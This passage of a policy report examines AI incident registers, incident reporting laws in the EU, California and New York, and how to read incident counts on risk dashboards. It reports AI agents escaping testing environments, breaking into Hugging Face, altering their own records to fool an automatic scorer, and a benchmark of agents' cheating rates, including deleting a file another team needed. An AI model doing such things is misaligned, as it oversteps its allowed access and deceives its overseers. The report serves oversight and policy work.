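- The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers escapes by models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot as well as OpenAI.
- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covers several developers, and followed an investigation by the state of Alabama.
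- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) joins the breach to an episode in which agents posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site.

Entries that cover more than one event are harder to fix than simple duplicates. Deleting one as a duplicate could remove the only record of another event, so someone has to split the entry first.

The last two entries have the wrong label. The summary of the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at named companies, but the entry is labelled a "hazard" with the explanation that no direct harm has occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) contains the same contradiction. It also attributes the breach to a new mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but OpenAI traced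 the attack to agents taking the ExploitGym test, so the title appears to name the wrong product. The contradictions probably arise because the software produces the label and the summary in separate steps, from different sets of articles.

Even the eight entries with the right label describe the harm differently. In the first, the model classified Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, while in others it classified the breach as harm to property. Only two of the eight list human rights among the types of harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) makes the related criticism that the monitor's automated method often records the people affected inconsistently. It uses a different dataset for its own analysis.

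Under this arrangement, OpenAI's models also label news about OpenAI for the monitor. These entries don't suggest favouritism, since the models labelled the breach an incident in most of them. Still, another company's model could easily check such cases. Outsiders can at least find these mistakes, because the OECD publishes the model's explanation with each entry.

### How human editors decide what is an incident

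In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to treat each article, lawsuit or official notice as a "report" and attach it to a record of the event it describes. In one of their examples, a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. Editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record. By the same rule, Alabama's investigation would not have been entered as a new incident.

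Grouping reports of the same event into one incident greatly reduces the total. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. If the editors had opened a new record for every report, the database would have appeared to hold about four times as many incidents.

*Incident 1604* is the AI Incident Database's record of the Hugging Face breach. It has 12 reports, including both companies' disclosures, and six editor's notes on how the facts emerged, the latest from 25 September. The editor used "reportedly" in the title and explained that the incident date, 11 July, is an inference from Hugging Face's account. The record lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties but omits Modal's customer, even though one of the attached reports is about that customer.

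Atherton and McGregor's five tests for an incident require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

The register's editors class a danger that has not yet led to an incident as an "issue". A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue until someone uses the attack. Forecasts and speculative scenarios normally do not qualify as incidents, so Bengio's warnings would be issues at most.

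Editors can keep one record for a whole campaign and another for a part of it that has its own victim, date or consequences, as long as they link the two. They could use this rule to give Modal's customer a separate record. The database groups repeated but distinct events under the first case as "variants" when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

Atherton and McGregor write that this database records public allegations without establishing whether each one is true. A lawsuit over a suicide after conversations with a chatbot can therefore qualify as an incident, with "allegedly" in the title, while the cause is still in dispute. An official who copied the database's incidents into a list of proven events would mislabel many of them.

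The two registers also classify near misses differently. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer. Atherton and McGregor treat this as an incident because something outside the AI system prevented the loss. The OECD would classify it as a hazard because the money never left the account. If the AI system's own safeguard had stopped the fraud, Atherton and McGregor would usually not count it as near harm. Adding or comparing the two registers' incident counts without adjusting for these differences would be misleading.

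The main drawback of human editing is that it's slow. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February through April 2026, just over one a day, and some of those were old cases that the editor found by searching Balkan news sources. That spring the database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Part of the gap is duplicates and errors in the monitor, and part is real events that the human editors haven't reached. Measuring each part would require checking a random sample of the OECD's entries by hand.

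### What the MIT tracker adds

The MIT AI Incident Tracker combines human and automated work, using language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Because the tracker does not search the news itself, it does not count several reports of one breach as separate incidents, but it also misses any incident missing from the database.

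The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) sends each incident to a Claude model twice. The first time, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and classifies the risk. The second time, it rates the severity of each harm from a structured list that omits the reports' commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications. The tool stores a short reason for every decision and rates whether the reports contained enough information. In spot-checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

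MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their agreement score was 0.31 on severity, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the EU risk levels, while four of the models did worse than chance. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for those levels, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on all five classifications.

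That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they used to measure the improvement, though they plan to keep some cases back for testing in future. They also compared each model with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion, while the score to beat was the reviewers' agreement before discussion. The two reviewers agreed so little on severity that a model could match their score without being very accurate.

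The low human score also suggests that officials can't rely much on severity ratings. Two officials are more likely to agree on how many people died or how much money was lost. If a register records these facts, officials can calculate a severity rating later and recalculate it if the scale changes.

### The fields an entry needs

A single label, "incident" or "hazard", has to cover several questions at once. An official can avoid most of the errors above by answering them in separate fields. Here is how three cases would look:

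| Field | Bengio's warning of October 2025 | The Hugging Face breach | Adam Raine's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | Expert warning | Company disclosures and an outside investigation | Lawsuit, which the company contests |
| Harm status | Feared | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Causal confidence | Not applicable | Established | Disputed |
| Duplicate link | Related to the warning of November 2024 | Main record, to which repeat entries point | None |
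| Revision date | Date of entry | Date of the latest change, with the earlier version kept | Date of the latest change, with the earlier version kept |

**Source type** records the kind of evidence an entry rests on, and should be accompanied by the exact words that support that classification. The coding instructions for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, require a verbatim quotation for every label and void any label whose quotation is not in the source material. Coders must record only what the sources report as having occurred, not what could occur. That rule alone would have prevented "death" from being recorded as a type of harm for the four warnings.

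**Harm status** needs at least five values: feared, narrowly avoided, alleged, confirmed and unclear. The study's coders treat harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm, which suits a study of public reports but is too loose for an official who wants to count proven events. "Unclear" is needed so that whoever enters an event doesn't have to guess. In an existing classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

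**Causal confidence** is how sure the official is that the AI system contributed to the harm. It must be recorded separately from harm status to deal with cases like Adam Raine's. A second opinion is worthwhile. The AI Incident Database has two annotators independently judge every incident for another classification, which requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. Causal confidence also differs from the confidence rating in Mylius's tool, which measures whether the reports contain enough information, because even detailed reports can leave the cause in doubt.

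A **duplicate link** connects a repeat entry to the main record for the same event. Linking the repeat is better than deleting it, because others may already have cited it. When the AI Incident Database merges two records, the retired record redirects readers to the one that was kept. The link should distinguish "same event" from "related event". Otherwise, an official might merge the record of the breach with that of another company's escaped model.

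The **revision date** shows when the official last judged the entry. The OECD's software writes the summary and details when it adds an entry, so an early mistake can stay in the register after investigators have corrected it. The register should record the date and reason for each change and keep the earlier version available. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a total rose because of new events or because an editor reclassified old ones.

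The official would count as proven events only main records with confirmed harm and an established cause. The breach would count once, however many articles appeared about it. Bengio's warning would not count, and Adam Raine's death would go into a separate total for harms with a disputed cause. If a court or an investigator later established that the chatbot contributed to his death, the official would change one field. The number of proven events would then go up without a new death, and the revision date would show why.

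## Requiring reports before harm is confirmed

News-based registers can list only what is already public. To learn of anything else, governments have to make companies report it, and several have recently passed laws that do. Officials will hear of a danger before it hurts anyone only if these laws cover events that haven't caused harm.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs about six weeks before the attack. A law that required companies to report such signs could have alerted officials in early June, rather than in late July, when a law covering only confirmed harm would have alerted them and OpenAI was already making the breach public.

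### The choices in designing a reporting law

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. A system can be designed to help people learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible for them. It rarely does both well, because people won't voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. After choosing an aim, drafters have five more specific choices to make.

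Policymakers have to decide who must report. Developers see most of the early signs of trouble, but other people see some too. In the US aviation regulator's database of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may likewise see harm that the model's developer never sees.

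The most important part of a reporting law is what triggers a report. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that required reports only for major harm would have excluded almost all of these incidents.

Companies can dispute when the countdown to a reporting deadline began. A short deadline is practical only if they can file a brief first report and correct it later.

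The drafters must also choose who sees the reports. A regulator can act on them, but researchers and rival companies could learn from them too.

Finally, policymakers decide how to protect those who report. Companies fear fines and lawsuits, and employees fear losing their jobs, so a law may offer confidentiality, anonymity or limited immunity.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone died and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that every category of serious incident requires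 harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights law. Near misses and dangerous test results therefore don't normally count.

In July 2026, an EU amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review. In practice, this has probably also delayed the duty to report incidents involving those systems. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

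Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and doesn't mention injury, so it is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring a report before harm. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a safety report describing their test results before they release a model, so officials should learn of a dangerous result that way.

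California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists four "critical safety incidents":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
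- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger applies when no harm has occurred, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. That exclusion makes sense, because a company might stop running such tests if every bad result became a legal matter. But it means that a developer can learn from such a test that its model would deceive it, without having to report an incident.

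Developers have 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so the theft of a model's weights wouldn't qualify if nobody had been hurt yet, however urgent the danger.

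California can also learn of dangerous test results more slowly, through routine disclosures. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

New York originally went much further, requiring developers to report events that had caused no harm. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use, and behaviour that no user had requested. Developers had to report such an event if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which the act defined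 as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four triggers but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* warns companies not to assume that they can wait for an investigation to finish.

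When the reporting period starts could matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds strong signs of deception on 1 March and confirms it on 22 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a developer in California might argue that it discovered the deception only when it confirmed it, and had until 6 April to report.

| Rule | Must a company report a near miss? | Must it report a dangerous test result? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
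|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | 2 to 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose duties and Code of Practice | Only a serious cybersecurity breach | Not as an incident, but in a safety report before release | 2 to 15 days for signatories | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Only some deception by a model | Not as an incident, but large developers send summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
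| New York's RAISE Act | Only some deception by a model | Not as an incident, but large developers send summaries | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes reporting triggers close to California's, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois also requires independent audits, which might uncover incidents companies failed to report. The main duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

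The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would remove most of the harm requirements. It would count unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt.

### Four ways a trigger can miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues examined whether reporting rules would catch the incidents they are meant for. They used rules from public health, finance and other fields to develop eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention, then applied them to ten AI incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents needed full escalation, two needed an alert, and three needed no international response. From this exercise, they identified four design patterns in existing rules that cause officials to miss incidents.

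The main problem with a law that requires reports only after confirmed harm is that developers can't tell whether they have a duty to report. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but will not see what that person does next in a laboratory. The people who could recognise the harm don't know that a model was involved.

Gomez and colleagues propose three events that should trigger an immediate report whether or not anyone has been hurt:

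1. a model gives assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. someone steals or leaks a model's weights;
3. a developer loses control of a model.

Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of requiring reports before harm is confirmed from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox or SARS without waiting to see whether the patient infects anyone else. They would require such reports only for dangers where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

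The three triggers would not be equally easy to apply. A company can usually establish whether someone has copied its weights. "Loss of control" is much vaguer, as the argument over the Hugging Face breach showed. Weapons assistance is also difficult to apply because chatbots answer many innocent questions about viruses. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance" and excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere. A similar limit would help here.

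Another pattern is **judging each incident alone**. In one of the ten cases, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate as a moderate harm, but the images together caused severe harm. To address this, EU rules require financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a working equivalent.

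Some laws also have thresholds that companies can't apply in practice. An AI developer would have to list all "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data to know whether it had infringed any. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is clear but very high. The EU's financial rules set clear thresholds that are easier to reach, such as whether an incident affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted over 24 hours.

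Some harms are ongoing rather than single events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. Such harm has no start date, so a rule about incidents would require a report either every day or never. They suggest a method banks use for fraud, in which firms measure the normal rate and report when it rises past an agreed limit. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean over 200,000 more people showing these signs, even if no single conversation stood out.

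That method requires a reliable baseline, which nobody has yet. Developers define distress differently, and a change to a company's detection software could make the rate jump or fall overnight. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

The proposed criteria also have gaps. They start with whether AI was a cause, so Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged a user's violent conversations. The user later carried out a school shooting. ChatGPT may not have contributed to the shooting, but officials would surely have wanted that report.

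### How the triggers would apply to known cases

Here is how the American rules and the proposed triggers might have applied to events from earlier sections, if all of them had been in force at the time:

| Event | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first signed | Proposed immediate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scientists use Claude for research that could support biological weapons | No known harm, so no report | Probably, as unauthorised use | Yes, if Claude's help counts as weapons assistance |
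| OpenAI's agents message one another and go online in May | No report | Arguably, as behaviour that no user requested | Only if this counts as loss of control |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July | Unclear | Probably, as a failure of controls | Probably, as loss of control |
| Hackers use Claude Code to break into organisations | Too little known harm, so no report | Arguably, as unauthorised use | Yes, according to Gomez and colleagues |

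It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July breach, because that depends on the law's deception trigger. Some agents altered their own records to fool an automatic scorer. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer isn't a form of "controls or monitoring", or that such small changes don't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

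Under the FRONTIER Act, whether a company has to report would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill's definitions don't explain. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a non-lawyer, takes the term to cover any model that breaks out of its testing environment. A company might argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off, but it would have to settle the question before its reporting deadline.

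The last row of the table is also debatable, because it isn't obvious which of the three immediate triggers the Claude Code campaign met. The hackers did not steal the model or build weapons of the kinds listed, and Anthropic was able to ban their accounts.

A company can only report a problem that its staff have recognised and passed on. No reporting trigger would have helped at OpenAI in early July, because the people in charge didn't understand what they were seeing.

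### Whether aviation's confidential reports would work for AI

Pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since 1975. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and notices in time can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, even if nobody was hurt and nobody else knows. The system then passes on warnings about hazards that others might face.

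Wei and Heim attribute the success of the US aviation safety reporting system largely to who runs it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, handed the system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA makes reports anonymous before anyone else sees them, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish people. The aviation industry also helped design the system, which has received over two million reports.

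The same approach failed on the railways, where a trusted host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough. The federal railway regulator set up a confidential system for reporting close calls and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

AI looks more like rail than aviation in some respects. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators would often need. Some of aviation's reporting programmes rely on trade unions, which barely exist in AI. AI also causes harm in many industries, so no single agency would be an obvious place to send reports.

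Anonymity would also be harder to provide than it is for pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the most capable AI models. A description of an unusual failure could easily reveal which company was involved. Pilots and regulators also know roughly what a near miss looks like because they can measure how close two aircraft came, whereas nobody can yet measure how close an AI agent came to causing a disaster.

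Giving the reports to an agency that can't punish anyone seems to be the idea most likely to transfer to AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, treats it as a problem that government AI safety institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement power. That lack of power would be an advantage in collecting reports of near misses. An institute could take reports from individual employees as well as companies, and might have heard from the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May.

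A voluntary system would still miss the events that companies most want to hide. The Future Society's summary therefore recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. Gomez and colleagues would require developers to report a few kinds of event before any harm occurs, since developers have the clearest view of these events and the least incentive to report them. A law could combine these proposals by requiring immediate reports of a short list of events, such as the theft of model weights, and leaving other near misses to a confidential system.

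### Objections to early reporting, and the replies

Companies complain about the burden of reporting, especially when several governments ask for the same information. A developer could soon have to report one incident to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and the EU, on different deadlines. This has already happened in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

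Reports in California and New York need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Both states can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes more work, which the states have reduced by copying one another's definitions.

Over-reporting is a more serious objection to broad triggers. Companies that fear a penalty may report everything, and officials could then overlook important reports. The Chamber (2023), a business group, predicted this when New York's financial regulator revised its cybersecurity rules, and asked for a threshold based on an event's importance. The same regulator will now receive reports under the RAISE Act. Unauthorised use of popular AI models is common, so the act's original wording could have led to a very large number of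 reports or long arguments about what counted as "demonstrable evidence".

But vague or narrow rules can also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted data breaches from reporting if the stolen data were encrypted, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A short list of specific events that must be reported would reduce both problems, though it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

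Lawyers worry that a report may become evidence against the company that files it. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Some companies may keep fewer records so that there is less to find. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not grant immunity.

Full immunity would be unfair to people like Adam Raine's parents, who need a company's records to make their case. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the underlying records. Companies would then gain nothing by reporting late, and victims could still use the records as evidence. The Future Society's summary also recommends exemptions from competition law so that rival developers could warn one another about failures.

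The penalties for failing to report are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the original act allowed ten times as much in each case. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but neither state's penalty applies to them.

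Employees may therefore matter more than fines. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can lawfully tell the state's Attorney General before any harm occurs, even about a danger that the company has no duty to report. New York's final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

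The opposite complaint is that the reports are kept secret. Cal OES promises confidentiality on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, where developers and the public can submit reports. Researchers can't use the law to obtain those reports, so they can't check whether a company described an incident fairly or whether officials acted on it. Defenders of confidentiality usually reply that companies would write less candidly if their reports were published, and that details of a security flaw could help criminals. Both points are fair, but they are better reasons to delay or edit a report than to withhold it permanently.

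California will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Because there are so few developers, the states may have to leave out a lot to keep companies anonymous. If California's first report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe, companies didn't report incidents, or dangerous events didn't count because they hurt nobody.

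## Reading counts and trends on a risk dashboard

Most ministers will see a risk dashboard rather than read a register entry by entry. A dashboard is a regularly updated display that turns the entries, or the results of tests on AI models, into a number or a line on a chart. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the page that introduces the university's incident tracker, AI incidents are on the rise. The number of reported incidents is rising, but that alone doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

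### Four factors behind one count

An incident count is roughly the product of four numbers:

count = uses × harms per use × share reported × share correctly classified

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year and one use in 1,000 causes harm, which makes 1,000 harms. If someone reports 10% of them, and the register classifies 90% of those reports correctly, the dashboard shows 90 incidents. The table changes the other three factors and keeps classification at 90%:

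| What changes | Uses | Harms per 1,000 uses | Actual harms | Share reported | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
| Reporting doubles | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 180 |
| Use doubles | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 180 |
| The system becomes twice as harmful | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 180 |
| Use doubles and the system becomes half as harmful | 2 million | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
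| The system becomes twice as harmful and reporting halves | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 90 |

When reporting rises from 10% to 20%, the count doubles even though the risk is the same. A new reporting law or a newspaper's interest in the subject could cause that rise. A flat line is just as ambiguous. In the last row, the system has become twice as harmful, but the dashboard shows no change.

Real counts are messier because registers also contain duplicates and events that don't belong there. Even without those, an official can't calculate the risk from the count alone. Santoro calls this the denominator problem because the missing figure is usually the number of occasions on which harm could have happened.

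It isn't always clear what the denominator should count. Nearly all the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. Santoro suggests that a hospital could count every output a model produces, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient visit in which it plays a part. If a hospital records 10 harms in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 5,000 visits, the rate is one in 100,000, one in 5,000 or one in 500. A vendor and a patients' group could each quote the rate that suits them, and both would be correct.

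### Estimating harm per use for cars and chatbots

Incident counts are easiest to interpret for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database's records, which come largely from the news.

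From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly count of incidents in the news-based database had a correlation of 0.123 with the monthly count of collisions that companies reported to the state. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two counts rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies were reporting collisions for almost the whole period. An official who relied on the news-based count would have learned very little about when collisions were becoming more common.

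Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the count was flat but the rate per mile fell. They take this as a sign that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than worsening safety. They may be right, but if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time. They also calculated the rate from the same news-based count that had tracked the collisions poorly.

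Chatbots don't have a mileage figure, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* constructs one. It estimates that Americans had 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in the first year and 4 million in the second. Bad replies therefore became about 1.7 times as common while exposure tripled, so the rate per conversation fell to about 0.55 of what it had been. (The paper prints this division upside down, but the answer is right.)

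The researchers estimated the number of these conversations rather than counting them. They took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every major chatbot. The share of bad replies came from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations, so the share in ordinary ones is probably lower. If the tests overstate the share equally in both years, the error cancels out of the trend. This is the best argument for trusting an estimated trend more than an estimated total, although it fails if the tests became easier or harder relative to real conversations.

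The researchers also simulated how errors in their four estimates would affect the result. In 58.6% of the simulations, exposure rose and the rate of bad replies fell. In 9.8%, both rose, and in the remaining 31.6% there was no clear trend.

Even if the central estimate is right, officials could reasonably draw different conclusions from it. The falling rate is more useful for judging whether safeguards are improving, while the extra 1.6 million bad replies matter more to someone planning mental health services. Neither figure measures injuries or deaths, because the researchers counted what chatbots wrote, not what happened to the people reading it.

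### What the OECD and MIT trends measure

Counts of reported events are **harm-based indicators**, which describe harm that has already happened or that someone has alleged. **Test-based indicators** measure how often a system misbehaves in an experiment, so they can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) belongs mostly to the first kind, though it also includes hazards. It sorts the stories in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and the share of others rises and falls.

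A theme's share of stories can fall while the number of stories about it grows. Suppose privacy accounts for 20 of 100 stories one year and 30 of 200 the next. Its share falls from 20% to 15%, even though the number of privacy stories rises by half. A minister who cut the privacy regulator's budget because the dashboard marked privacy as "declining" would have misread the chart.

In a talk at a scientific conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents in the news was rising, but that their rate relative to all AI-related events the monitor detected was stable. This suggests that the rise may be part of a general growth in AI news. But the rate is measured against news events rather than uses, so it doesn't show whether AI has become more dangerous. A stable rate could hide an improvement if use has grown faster than coverage, or a deterioration if journalists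 have lost interest in routine AI accidents.

The MIT tracker also reports its trends mostly as shares of incidents. MIT finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. The share attributed to systems that were not capable or robust enough has fallen, but that could happen without AI becoming more reliable. If such failures stayed at 100 a year while all other incidents rose from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 50% to 25%.

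Simon Mylius, who helped develop the tracker's classification tool, told TIME that the underlying database lumps together technologies as different as self-driving cars and chatbots. That makes overall trends very hard to see. A chart of one technology is easier to interpret, though it covers fewer incidents.

Adjusting the count of deepfake incidents changes when the rise appears to begin. The raw count in the AI Incident Database stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Abraham and colleagues adjusted it for public attention, using Google searches, and for the spread of deepfake software, using the number of programmers who had bookmarked it on GitHub. The adjusted series starts rising in March 2022. An earlier warning would be valuable, but bookmarks are a weak measure of use because they don't show how many deepfakes anyone made.

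Demand for such findings can easily exceed the evidence for them. Abraham and colleagues recount how an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model in 2026. Four days later, the Guardian described the post as a study in its headline, "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

### Test rates: how often agents cheat

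Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The dashboard has 17 benchmarks on subjects from chemical weapons to flattery. One measures "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a way to pass a check without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

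Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
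| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

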